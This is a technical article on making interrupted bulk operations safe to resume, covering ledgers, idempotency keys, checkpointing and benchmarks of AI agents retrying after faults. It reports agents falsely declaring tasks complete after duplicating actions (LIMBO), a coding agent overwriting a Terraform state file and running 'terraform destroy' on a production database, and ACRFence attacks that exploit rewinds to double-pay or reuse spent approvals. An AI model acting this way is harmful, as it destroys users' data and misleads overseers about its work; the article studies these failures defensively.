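If an agent halts partway through the command from the Shopify listing, "Raise prices 10% on low-stock items under $20", and then runs the query again, it can raise some prices twice. A product already raised from $15 to $16.50 still matches, as does every changed product that began below about $18.18. One raised from $19 to $20.90 no longer matches. Stock levels also change, so products that sold well during the halt join the list and restocked products drop out.

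Marking each changed product and asking for "all prices not yet updated" prevents the second increase, but the list can still change. If the shop adds 500 products during the halt at prices that already include the increase, those products have no mark, so the agent raises their prices by another 10%.

This kind of query can go wrong even if the operation is never interrupted. Suppose the agent fetches the results 200 at a time. It changes the first 200 products, which then stop matching, and asks for results 201 to 400. By then the next 200 products have moved up into the first 200 places, so the agent skips them. If it continues this way, it will miss half the catalogue without seeing an error.

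A manifest avoids all of these problems because the agent runs the query once, before the first write, and then works from the saved list. If the shop has deleted a product in the meantime, the agent notes that in the ledger and moves on. The shop's owner can decide separately whether the price rise should also cover new products.

When IDs only increase, a saved range can replace the full list. GitLab's *Batched background migrations* describes how the code-hosting platform changes large tables this way. GitLab fixes the lowest and highest ID when it queues the operation, so rows added later fall outside the range, and developers must make sure that the application writes those rows correctly. Similarly, if developers queue a separate operation for each partition of a table, GitLab doesn't include partitions created afterwards. Within each batch, the job can still test a condition. One of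 GitLab's examples gives an expiry time only to login tokens that have none, which is safe because a token that has received one no longer matches.

### Four places to crash around one write

Suppose the agent's software handles each price in three steps. It records in the ledger what it is about to do, sends the write, and then records that the write is complete. Databases use the same idea, called write-ahead logging, to recover from crashes. For a product going from $20 to $22, a crash can leave four situations:

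| When the crash happens | Ledger entry | Actual price | What to do on resuming |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Before recording the intent | None | $20 | Process the item normally |
| After the intent, before the effect | In progress | $20 | Check the price, then send the write |
| After the effect, before recording completion | In progress | $22 | Check the price, then mark it complete |
| After recording completion | Complete | $22 | Skip the item |

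When an entry is marked "in progress", the price may be either old or new. More careful record-keeping can't remove this ambiguity while the ledger and the price are in separate systems, because a crash can always happen between the two writes.

Recording the intent is still worthwhile because it limits how much the agent has to check. If 20 workers each change one price at a time, at most 20 entries are in progress when the operation halts. If the ledger listed only completed items, the agent might have changed any of the 623,800 remaining products without recording it.

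The entry should contain the exact request and its idempotency key, so the agent can send the same request again. This matters most when the check finds the old price, because the original request may be delayed and still arrive.

Some programs mark an item complete before acting on it rather than after. If the program crashes between the two steps, the item is skipped instead of repeated. For a marketing email, missing a recipient may be better than emailing them twice.

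Ruby on Rails' *Active Job Continuation* documents a simpler scheme for Rails, a widely used web application framework. In its example, a job processes a record and then advances a cursor, so a crash between the two repeats at least that record. At a Rails checkpoint, the job checks whether it should stop, and Rails saves the cursor in the job's stored data when it interrupts or retries the job. A sudden kill therefore probably loses all progress since the job last started. Dementyev (2026), in *Durable orchestration on Rails*, calls this Rails 8.1 feature a real step forward, but argues that today's workflows also need durable state across steps and a way to pause and resume.

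### Saving progress together with the data

If the prices and the ledger are in the same database, one transaction can change a price and mark its entry complete, so the entry can't be left ambiguously "in progress". A transaction can save an idempotency key together with a change in the same way. Vitess, for example, saves its progress in the same transaction as the rows it copies.

The transaction can also cover a group of items. The agent could change 200 prices and move a cursor forward by 200 in one transaction, though this would briefly lock those rows. If the connection fails during the commit, the agent can read the cursor to find out whether it succeeded.

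A listing on another company's marketplace can't be part of the shop's transaction, so the agent needs reconciliation, which compares the ledger with the target and settles the differences. It should first stop any old worker from writing, for example with a fencing token, because that worker may change prices while the agent is checking them. It then reads the actual price for each entry in progress. If the new price is there, it marks the entry complete. If the old price is there and no delayed request can still arrive, it sends the write. Any entry it can't settle should stay open until a person has looked at it.

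It's also worth checking some of the entries marked complete, because a ledger can be wrong. GitLab warns developers that if code catches an error, logs it and carries on, the system may mark a failed batch as successful. For critical data, GitLab requires a final check of the data itself. Its page for administrators, *Check migrations before upgrade*, includes commands that mark all jobs in a failed operation as successful without running them. The page says to contact support before using these commands, because they can cause data loss. Afterwards, the ledger shows the operation as finished, and any unfinished work can be found only by checking the data.

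### Measuring what each safeguard does

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested these safeguards by removing them one at a time. It is a single-author preprint from November 2026 and has not been peer reviewed.

Xu collected 96 responses from two language models, each proposing an action for one of 24 test cases, and replayed them throughout the experiment. The actions were adding an alert, creating or updating a ticket, and moving a case to a new state if it was in the expected earlier one. A custom harness carried out the actions, and the target kept its own record of what actually happened. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

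Three of the ten kinds of fault were crashes after recording the intent, just before the effect, and after the effect but before recording completion. The other seven were lost or delayed responses, duplicate requests, failures to record completion, pauses and stops, invalid permissions, failures to save evidence, and tampering with saved evidence.

The full version of the harness had a ledger, idempotency keys that the target enforced, and reconciliation after a crash. It produced no repeated effects in 200 trials with either a crash after the effect or a duplicate request. Each of three simpler versions, which had none of these safeguards, produced 117. The results for the full version and two cut-down versions of it show what the individual parts do:

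| Version | Repeated effects | Effects with no final ledger entry | Outcomes left ambiguous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full | 0 of 200 | 0 of 170 | 0 of 100 |
| Without the ledger functions | 0 of 300 | 170 of 170 | 0 of 100 |
| Without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Both cut-down versions kept the keys, and neither repeated an effect. But without reconciliation, the harness couldn't determine the outcome of any action when it crashed between the effect and the completion record. In a bulk billing operation, the keys would prevent customers from being charged twice, but nobody could tell which customers had paid.

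Some of these results follow almost directly from the design. An effect can hardly have a final ledger entry when Xu has removed the ledger functions. The drop in recoveries from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300 is more informative. The ambiguity in the last row also depends on the choice not to resend unfinished actions in the harness. Resending could have settled some of those cases with a service such as Stripe, which returns the saved response when a request repeats an idempotency key.

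The number of repeated effects overstates the practical harm. In a later set of trials with lost or delayed responses, the simpler versions repeated 66 of 100 actions. About half of these were ticket updates, where writing the same values twice may make no difference. None moved a case to a new state, because the target rejected the second attempt when the case was no longer in the expected state. A version check gives the same protection.

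The safeguards made the system much slower. On Linux, the full version handled about 42 actions a second and the simplest version about 319. At those speeds, a million price changes would take 6.6 hours instead of 52 minutes. On Windows, where the harness saved its data to a USB drive, the difference was about sevenfold. Each action also used roughly 10 kilobytes more storage, or 10 gigabytes for a million. Part of this overhead comes from sealing the evidence against tampering, which many shops wouldn't need.

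The record-keeping also caused halts, because the full version did not mark an action complete until it had saved the evidence. In 100 trials where Xu forced that save to fail, 75 actions remained unresolved, even though the target had often carried them out.

Xu built both the harness and the target, ran them together on one machine at a time, and hasn't published the code or data. The 7,513 trials reuse 24 cases, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. They are stronger evidence for the direction of the results than for any particular rate. The models made no decisions after a fault, so the study tests the software around an agent and not the agent's judgement.

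### How often should progress be saved?

If saving progress is slow, saving after every item may take more time than redoing the work lost in an interruption. In 1974 John Young published a simple approximation for the best interval between checkpoints.

Let *C* be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, *M* the average time between halts and *T* the interval between checkpoints. Saving takes up a fraction C/T of the running time. A halt lands on average halfway through an interval and loses T/2 of work, which adds T/(2M). The total share of time lost is therefore

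C/T + T/(2M)

and it is smallest when the two parts are equal, at

T = √(2CM)

With 2 seconds per checkpoint and 4 hours (14,400 seconds) between halts, T = √(2 × 2 × 14,400) = √57,600 = 240 seconds.

| Interval | Time spent saving | Time spent repeating work | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 minute | 3.3% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| 4 minutes | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| 16 minutes | 0.2% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| 30 minutes | 0.1% | 6.3% | 6.4% |

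A rough estimate of *M* is good enough, because an interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total only from 1.7% to 2.1%. The formula assumes that halts are much rarer than checkpoints and come at random. An agent that always fails when its context fills up doesn't halt at random, so it would do better to save just before the limit.

The bigger problem is that the formula counts only time. At 50 items a second, a four-minute interval covers 12,000 items, so when the agent halts, it has processed an average of 6,000 since the last checkpoint. Repeating them only takes two extra minutes if the agent is setting prices from a manifest, but if it is sending emails, 6,000 customers get a second one.

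When the agent can't safely repeat an action, it therefore needs to save a ledger entry for each item before and after acting, however long that takes. A single operation can use both methods. For example, the agent could save a cursor every four minutes while it changes prices, and keep a ledger entry for each customer it notifies about the changes.

### An ordinary resumable job at GitLab

GitLab's system for changing large tables keeps one record per batch, which suits steps that are safe to repeat. Some of its tables are so large that being able to resume is essential. GitLab describes one operation on 4.7 billion rows that would have taken about seven months. Its engineers reduced that to about two months by dividing the rows into four ranges and processing them in parallel.

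The system first saves a record of the table, the range of IDs, the batch size and the pause between batches. For each batch, a worker creates a job record with its own start and end IDs, runs the job and saves the result. In one example, each batch has 1,000 rows, which the job changes 100 at a time. After reaching the end of the range, the system retries any failed jobs. If a job keeps failing because the database takes too long, the system splits it into two smaller ones.

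A retry runs the whole batch again, so GitLab requires every job to be idempotent. It also doesn't let these jobs use the application's own code, because a new version of GitLab may go live while the operation is running, and rows changed after the upgrade could then follow different rules from those changed before it.

This system halts routinely. It checks the database's health after every job and waits ten minutes if the database is under strain, so the code for resuming gets regular use, much as Candea and Fox recommended. An administrator can also pause the work, but the current batch finishes first. According to GitLab, a batch can take up to 48 hours on a large installation, so a job that is damaging data could keep running for that long after someone tries to pause it.

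GitLab also blocks upgrades to a newer version until these operations finish. This makes it hard to abandon an operation halfway, as a shop might with its old name column.

### Replaying a program from its history

Durable execution is a more general approach. The developer writes the operation as an ordinary program, and a platform saves the result of every completed step. After a crash, the platform runs the program again from the top. When the program reaches a step with a saved result, the platform returns that result instead of running the step again. The first step without a saved result runs normally, and the operation continues from there.

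For the price rise, the program could be a loop over 100 slices, with each slice as one step. If it crashes in slice 38, the loop runs again from the beginning, gets through the first 37 slices almost instantly by using their saved results, and then starts on slice 38. In Temporal, one of the best-known platforms of this kind, the saved history is called the Event History. Microsoft's Azure Durable Functions and an AWS service work similarly.

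Temporal claims in its documentation that after a crash it recreates the program's earlier state "so it can continue right where it left off". The claim covers the state of the program but not that of a remote service. If slice 38 had changed 6,200 prices before the crash but the history has no result for it, the whole slice runs again, so the work inside a step still has to be idempotent or have its own ledger.

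Replay works only if the program makes the same decisions each time. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK* calls a program deterministic if the same input always produces the same commands in the same order. This requirement applies to the code that coordinates the steps because, as AWS's *Determinism during replay* explains, anything outside a step runs again on every replay.

Suppose the program always picks the slice with the highest sales next, and looks up the sales figures outside a step. Before the crash, it picked slice 12 first. By the time of the replay, the figures have changed, and it picks slice 60. If the platform returned the first saved result, the program would treat slice 60 as finished and never update its prices. Temporal compares each command with the history and stops the replay when they don't match, which is inconvenient but much safer. Editing the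 loop during a halt can cause the same mismatch.

The remedy is to put anything that can vary, such as the time, a random number or the result of a database query, inside a step, so that replay uses the saved result. Calls to a language model belong there too, because the model may return different actions if it is called again after a crash. Working through a manifest in a fixed order avoids the sales problem.

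Microsoft notes that the coordinating code can write the same log message again each time it replays, so an investigator who counts log lines to find out how many slices ran may get too high a number.

### A missing ledger and then the wrong one

*How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how Alexey Grigorev, who runs the free online course provider DataTalks.Club, lost the course platform's database on the night of 26 February 2026. It happened while an agent was cleaning up after an operation that he had stopped partway.

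The platform ran on AWS, and he managed it with Terraform, which creates and removes cloud resources such as servers and databases to match a written configuration. Terraform keeps a state file, in effect a ledger of the resources it has created. On each run it compares the configuration, the state file and what actually exists, according to Grafana Labs' *Reliable, repeatable deployments*.

Grigorev wanted to add a second website to the same setup, which would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code, the agent he was using, advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he chose to combine them. He had also just moved to a new computer, and the state file was still on the old one.

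At about 10 p.m. he let the agent run Terraform. Without the state file, Terraform had no record of the existing platform and began to create it all again. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said the plan listed about a hundred new resources when he had expected five or six. He stopped the run, but it had already created some duplicates.

Grigorev then asked the agent to work out which resources were new and delete only those. The agent had no proper record to check against, but this seemed to go well. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer, including the original state file, and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive over the working folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev didn't notice.

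When the agent couldn't delete some of the duplicates, it proposed running "terraform destroy", arguing that Terraform had created them and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead. The command removes everything listed in the state file, and the file now listed the real platform, so it deleted the network, the servers, the automatic backups and the database, which held two and a half years of students' work.

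The agent's argument would have been sound an hour earlier, because the file that Terraform had started on the new computer should have listed what the cancelled run created. The same command would then probably have removed only the duplicates. The restored file was also accurate, but it belonged to a different operation. A ledger should therefore name its operation, and any program that uses the ledger to decide what to delete should check that name first. Reviewing the list of resources before the deletion would also have revealed the mistake, because the production database was on it.

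AWS support found a copy of the backup that Grigorev couldn't see in his AWS account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. This is his own version of events, from an interview published by Rootly, which sells incident management tools.

Afterwards he moved the state file to shared storage, so it no longer depends on one laptop. This prevents the file from going missing again, but it wouldn't have stopped the deletion, since a destroy command works just as well with a shared file. To guard against another deletion, he turned on deletion protection, made backups outside Terraform's control, and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. According to the interview, he also gave the new website its own Terraform project, as Claude had suggested at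 the start.

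## Do AI agents resume correctly after an interruption?

An agent without a ledger has to work out where it stopped from its conversation, the running text of instructions, tool calls and results that the harness sends to the model. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the best models rarely repeat a finished action if they can look it up, but often repeat one that is still in progress and then usually report that the task is complete.

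### An agent's memory and the state of the world

An agent framework's checkpoint normally stores the conversation and the program's variables. Restoring the checkpoint returns both to their saved state, but it doesn't undo changes made to outside services since then.

Suppose the agent raising a million prices last saved its conversation after slice 20 and crashed 6,200 items into slice 38. When the conversation is restored, the agent continues with slice 21 and raises 176,200 prices a second time. The opposite error occurs if somebody restores the shop's database to its state after slice 20 but leaves the agent's conversation ending with slice 37. The agent then continues with slice 38 and skips the 170,000 prices in slices 21 to 37.

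Ordinary programs can lose their place in the same way, but a well-written one sends the same request when it restarts from the same state. An AI agent may not, because its model generates the request again. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors can change the text even at temperature zero, a setting that should make a model always pick its most likely next word. If a restored agent rewords an email or makes up a new reference number, the service can't detect that this is a second attempt.

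### A transfer that went through twice

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a random reference number, which the bank uses to recognise repeats, and the transfer succeeds. The agent then calls a service that confirms receipts. Bob controls this service, and it returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent sends the $500 again with a new reference number, so the bank records two ordinary transfers and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

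Zheng and colleagues reproduced this with Claude Code running an open model, Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 runs without one. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the agent had no reason to pay again without a restore. With only 10 restored runs, the true rate of double payment after a restore could also be as low as about 70%.

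An ordinary program would fail in the same way if it created a random reference after its last checkpoint. Saving the reference before the first attempt, the usual rule for idempotency keys, would have let the bank recognise the repeat. Rewording the request can also change a key that software calculates from its content.

A restore can also bring back permission that somebody has already used. Suppose an employee gets a manager's single-use approval to delete Alice's data, and the agent deletes it. The employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval. The agent still has the approval token but no memory of using it, so the employee can tell it to delete another customer's data. In the experiment, both attempts succeeded when the service checked only the token's signature. When the service kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt.

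Zheng and colleagues propose a defence called ACRFence, which would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. If only incidental details differed, such as the reference number, ACRFence would return the saved reply without sending the call (a replay). If the purpose differed, for example because the recipient was new, it would block the call until the agent explicitly started a new branch of work (a fork). It would also warn the agent before it reused a spent credential.

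They tested the attacks but not the defence, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or be deliberately tricked. If Bob has sent two invoices for $500, paying the second might look like paying the first again. A bulk operation with a ledger can use item numbers to distinguish the two payments, without relying on a model.

### What agent frameworks promise

Zheng and colleagues also collected complaints about 12 frameworks and tools, including Claude Code, Cursor and LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. They list at least 45 reports and found no framework that guaranteed each tool call would take effect only once. A LangGraph maintainer confirmed that resuming can run tools again and acknowledged that the framework's architecture makes this hard to fix. The list mixes different faults, though, including a finding that undoing one agent's work in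 Cursor can revert another's. It is evidence that the trouble is widespread, but it doesn't measure how often it happens.

More recent versions still behave inconsistently. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five frameworks, mostly with fixed scripts in place of a language model, so that any fault came from the framework itself. No two behaved alike. Three of them document what happens to finished work:

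| Framework | Documented rule for finished work | Behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | It does not run again | Completed steps ran again after a restore |
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Saved results replace completed tasks | Held after a pause for human input, but recorded work ran again after a sudden kill |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Code before a wait may run again and must be safe to repeat | As documented |

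Khan also had several processes resume the same paused run after one approval. In 36 of 40 combinations, every process carried out the approved action, so one approval could release as many payments as there were processes. An optional check in the shared store fixed this by letting only one process continue. Khan has not yet released the code, and the tests don't measure how often these faults occur in practice.

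The frameworks leave much of the protection to developers, according to their documentation. LangGraph's documentation recommends making workflows deterministic and idempotent and wrapping side effects in tasks. According to LlamaIndex's *durable workflows*, a step that was running when the program saved its state restarts from the beginning.

Developers can also run LangGraph under Temporal, a durable execution platform. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* describes running each step either as a separate activity, with its own time limits and retries, or inside the program that Temporal replays, where the step must be deterministic. Either way, Temporal keeps the record of progress outside the agent, but each step still has to be safe to repeat.

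*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the model's replies and tool results recorded before a checkpoint, so the side effects of those steps don't happen again. Everything after the checkpoint runs live. If the agent crashes later, any side effects between the checkpoint and the crash can still happen twice.

### Nine models and twelve faults

LIMBO, a benchmark by Li, tests what agents do when they can't tell whether a request worked. It simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The tasks include billing several customers and announcing a new release, and Li ends each instruction by asking for every action to happen exactly once. Nine models ran in a minimal harness, and some also ran in three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. Li graded 25,930 episodes.

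In the LIMBO benchmark, an agent can wait, ask a simulated human operator, or finish with a list of actions it is unsure about. The benchmark records every effect in a log hidden from the agent. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

There are twelve kinds of fault:

- Four are timeouts. The service never runs the request, runs it but loses the reply, runs it 90 seconds later, or runs it after a delay of up to two hours.
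- Two are server errors, one for a request that failed and one for a request that in fact succeeded.
- One is a timeout on a batch that the service has half finished.
- One is a double delivery, in which the service runs a request twice and reports success.
- Four are plain refusals, such as a rate limit or an outage.

Plain refusals rarely caused duplicates. For the other faults, the outcome depended largely on whether the agent could find out what had happened by looking immediately. The table gives the share of episodes with a duplicate, except in the last column:

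| Model | Lost reply, false error or half-finished batch | Request 90 seconds late | Double delivery | Exactly one effect, all faults |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% | 71% |
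| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% | 71% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% | 51% |

Li classes the first six as frontier models. After a lost reply alone, they duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked before retrying. The rate rose to 56% with a late request and 74% with a double delivery. The double-delivery figures are almost identical across models because nothing prompts the agent to check, so the result depends on the kind of write. The late-request figures are uncertain by roughly 15 points either way, so only the larger gaps between models are informative.

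With the same models, the harness made little difference to the duplicate rate, which was 27% to 30% for the three production harnesses and 26% for the minimal one.

The wording of the task mattered more. When Li removed the sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that the agent could resolve by checking, and from 58% to 71% after late requests. Many real instructions don't include such a sentence. There was also no sign that the models took more care with irreversible actions. After an unclear failure, they repeated 9.6% of emails and comments without checking, compared with 6.3% of reversible actions, though the difference could be due to chance.

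### Why looking first can fail

Li's proof about double charges explains the high figures for late requests. The agent can't tell a late request from a lost one until the late one takes effect. If the service accepts no idempotency key and effects take a time λ to appear in a search, any method that always replaces a lost request within a time T will duplicate a request that takes effect after more than T + λ.

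The proof doesn't cover an agent that declines to finish the task itself. In one recorded run, GPT-6 Astra posted an announcement, received a timeout, found no post and asked the operator for help. The original post appeared later, and because the agent hadn't resent it, there was no duplicate. Across the late-request tests, 84 episodes ended without the agent resending anything, and only about 1% of those had a duplicate.

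A reused idempotency key removes the problem, as Li also proves, because the original request and every repeat then share one key.

Agents without a key often tried waiting, but they misjudged how long to wait. All 123 that waited at least a minute before resending produced a duplicate. Suppose an email goes out 90 seconds after the agent requests it and appears in the sent folder two minutes later, 210 seconds after the request. An agent that allows only for the folder's delay might search after 150 seconds, find nothing and send a second email.

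In a separate experiment, Li had software hold each retry for a set time and then check whether the first attempt had worked. The table shows how often the action took effect exactly once. The variable delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours.

| Method | Fixed delay of 90 seconds | Variable delay | Average time per task, variable delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent alone | 39% | 34% | 2.8 min |
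| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | Not tested | |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Keys on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 min |

A two-minute wait works very well if every request finishes within 90 seconds. Li spread the variable delays evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the wait covers only about another 13% of requests. Delays in real services may follow a different pattern.

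### What happened when every write had a key

In LIMBO's normal setting, only billing and one social platform accept idempotency keys. Li also ran four models with keys available on every write that wasn't already idempotent. The models attached keys in 98% of episodes with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

Li also tested a layer of software called a guard. The guard adds keys where a service accepts them, looks for an earlier effect before allowing a repeat, and blocks some repeats that it can't check. These are the duplicate rates for the four models together:

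| Fault | Agent alone | With guard | With keys | With both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lost reply | 9% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| False server error | 21% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Half-finished batch | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request 90 seconds late | 61% | 68% | 9% | 7% |
| Double delivery | 74% | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The half-finished batch is the closest of these faults to a halted bulk operation. The agent sends four database rows in one request, the service adds the first two, and the agent receives only a timeout. It should then look up the rows and add the missing two. With a key, the agent could repeat the whole batch, because the service continued where it had stopped. The guard also prevented duplicates, since this database shows new rows immediately. Only one of the twelve task types contains a batch, so the 25% is a rough figure. It could well be higher for a slice of 10,000 items, where comparing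 the rows takes much more work.

When GPT-6 Sol, one of the strongest models, was told that the guard would check before any repeat, it asked the operator for help in 3% of episodes instead of 12%. The guard's check couldn't detect a request still in flight, so the model's duplicate rate after late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

Automatic retries in the software beneath the model did more damage. When Li added the kind of silent retry that many software libraries use by default, the share of episodes in which the action took effect exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. When a reply was lost, the software repeated the action before the model received any message about the problem.

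Even when every write accepted an idempotency key, agents sometimes left the key out or changed it. Agents repeated 432 late requests with the original key, and none produced a duplicate. In another 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of the repeats produced a duplicate. Two agents gave the repeat a new key, in one case by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both duplicated the action.

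LIMBO is a single-author preprint, and its services are simulations that Li modelled on real ones. The tasks are short or medium-length, the human operator answers truthfully in all but one set of tests, and Li chose the pattern of variable delays. After registering the original plan, Li added the tests with universal keys and long waits. These limits affect the exact rates more than the two proofs, which don't depend on the simulation.

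### Reports of success after a duplicate

In Li's main experiment, 1,279 episodes ended with at least one duplicate. In 90% of these, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. A manager reading those reports would have had no reason to check for a second charge or email.

Many of these false reports were honest mistakes. By Li's rates, roughly four fifths of the duplicates followed a late request or a double delivery. After a double delivery, the agent had received an ordinary success message and had nothing to report. But after a late request, the agent had seen a timeout and could have listed the action as uncertain.

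In one recorded run, Claude Opus 5.5 worked carefully but still gave a false report. The agent posted an announcement on LinkedIn and received a timeout. It checked the list of posts, found nothing and posted again. It then checked the list once more, opened a ticket, sent an email and reported the task as completed. Each check was accurate at the time, but the original post appeared 90 seconds after the first request, and the state the agent had reported no longer held.

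### When a fault strikes in the middle of a change

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure an agent's ability to recover separately from its ability to do a task. The researchers ran every task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault. The main experiment had 2,880 of these pairs, covering 12 workflows and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. In each faulty run, the service completed a change but the agent lost the reply.

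The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs and 39.0% of the runs with a fault. In pairs where the normal run succeeded, the agents recovered from the fault 46.7% of the time. Unlike in LIMBO, the recovery method was part of the experiment. In the simplest version, software repeated a failed call up to three times. These results therefore reflect the method at least as much as the model's judgement.

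Adding idempotency keys to the calls raised the recovery rate from 42.8% to 53.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The effect varied sharply between workflows, and only three of the 12 used services that recognised keys. Recovery rose from 40% to 100% for a subscription renewal and from 65% to 100% for an international transfer, but stayed at 0% for a service that ignored keys.

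Sah and colleagues later tested two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. With ordinary keys, the models recovered in 33% of the tasks they could do normally. When the researchers made every service recognise keys, the recovery rate rose to 97%, with no duplicates. Most of the remaining failures came from invalid model responses before the agent had called any tool.

Keys did nothing, however, when the fault struck in the middle of a change. The next table covers four workflows that have several internal steps, again with the newer models, and counts only tasks that the agent could complete normally:

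| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault halfway through | Reply lost after the change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repeat the call | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Repeat it with a key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Keep a local journal and repeat | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then repeat if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

The middle column matters most for bulk operations. Checking helped with only one of the four workflows, a switch to a new version of a cloud service, where it confirmed that the new version already existed, so the agent could go on to redirect traffic. In another workflow, a lock file left by the interrupted step blocked Git, the version-control system. In the storage workflow, the check couldn't detect a partial upload.

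In LIMBO, batches sent with an idempotency key recovered every time because the simulated service saved its position within each batch. The keys in UndoBench identified a call but didn't repair a half-finished change. Before relying on one key for a whole batch, a team therefore needs to know whether the service will respond to a retry by continuing the batch, returning the old error or refusing the request. If the documentation doesn't cover this, a separate key for each item is safer.

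UndoBench has only 12 main workflows, and repeating them thousands of times doesn't add variety. The experiments also hardly test undoing, because Sah and colleagues left out recovery through compensating actions and didn't test faults during an undo.

### Can the wording of a key change the decision?

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tests one decision, whether a model retries, waits or stops after a call times out and a search finds nothing. In each case, an agent has asked a service to start a software build, open an issue, publish a release or post a comment. Liu and colleagues collected 1,728 such choices.

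They apply each choice to three possible situations: the original request failed, it is still running, or it worked but doesn't appear in the search yet. A retry counts as justified if it reuses the original key while the service still honours it, or if the evidence shows that the original request hasn't taken effect and won't do so later. An unprotected retry creates a duplicate in the last two situations, and giving up leaves the work undone in the first.

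In the first experiment, the original request had a valid key, and the prompt explained exactly how keys worked. Some prompts also displayed a second key that offered no protection. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of three related models, responded very differently depending on how the prompt described that key:

| Description of the second key | Used the original key | Used the wrong key | Left the outcome unresolved |
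|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No second key | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |

The pattern persisted with other phrases. Decisions were correct in 27 of 120 cases for descriptions like the first, and in 113 of 120 for descriptions like the second. The other two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose the right key every time. Liu and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off, and the phrase "recovery key" arguably makes the mistake more likely. Still, an agent working through a long log could easily come across keys from other requests.

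In the second experiment, there was no key and the prompt didn't say that the search might be out of date. Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry in 84% of 768 decisions. They did so 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" was the first option. Liu and colleagues don't call either choice wrong, because the prompt gave so little information, but the order of the options shouldn't affect whether an agent sends a second request.

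### Where the studies agree

These studies score the same behavior differently. Suppose an agent's first request to charge a customer is lost, and the agent repeats it without using an idempotency key or checking whether the first charge went through. The customer pays once, so LIMBO and UndoBench count a success. RetryBench counts an unjustified retry, because the agent had no way to know that repeating the charge was safe.

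The studies also differ in how much of a task they cover. In a side test with no usable key, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol left the outcome unresolved in all 128 decisions. In LIMBO, which covered whole tasks, a model with the same name duplicated 65% of late requests. The prompts and settings differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a model that is cautious in a single decision won't necessarily be cautious throughout a task.

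A more serious gap is that LIMBO and UndoBench interrupt requests but leave the agent running, so its conversation still contains the first attempt and any idempotency key it used. An agent restored after a crash may have lost both. LIMBO's duplicate rates may therefore understate the rates for agents that restart from an old checkpoint. ACRFence tests that situation, but with one model and 10 restored transfers.

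The results agree most clearly that repeating a request was reliably safe when the service recognised its idempotency key and the key stayed the same. Models often failed to keep it the same. Restored agents made up new references in ACRFence, two agents changed their keys in LIMBO, and Luna picked the wrong key in RetryBench.

### Keeping progress and keys outside the model

This suggests that the model can decide what to do next, but ordinary software should record progress, create each key and attach it to the request. Li's results partly support this. With a key available on every write, GPT-5.6 Sol produced no duplicates in any of the four harnesses, compared with 35% to 37% before. But it also produced none without the guard, so a strong model can handle its own keys as long as it remembers them. The main reasons to use outside software are therefore crashes and weaker models.

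Two experiments tested what happens when the software around the agent crashes. In one, described in *Nexus* (2026), the agent's process dies after an outside service has completed the third of six stages but before the agent has recorded it. Without a journal, the earlier stages ran again. With only a journal, the system couldn't determine whether the third stage had worked, so it paused. With both a journal and a service that recognised keys, no effects were repeated in six runs.

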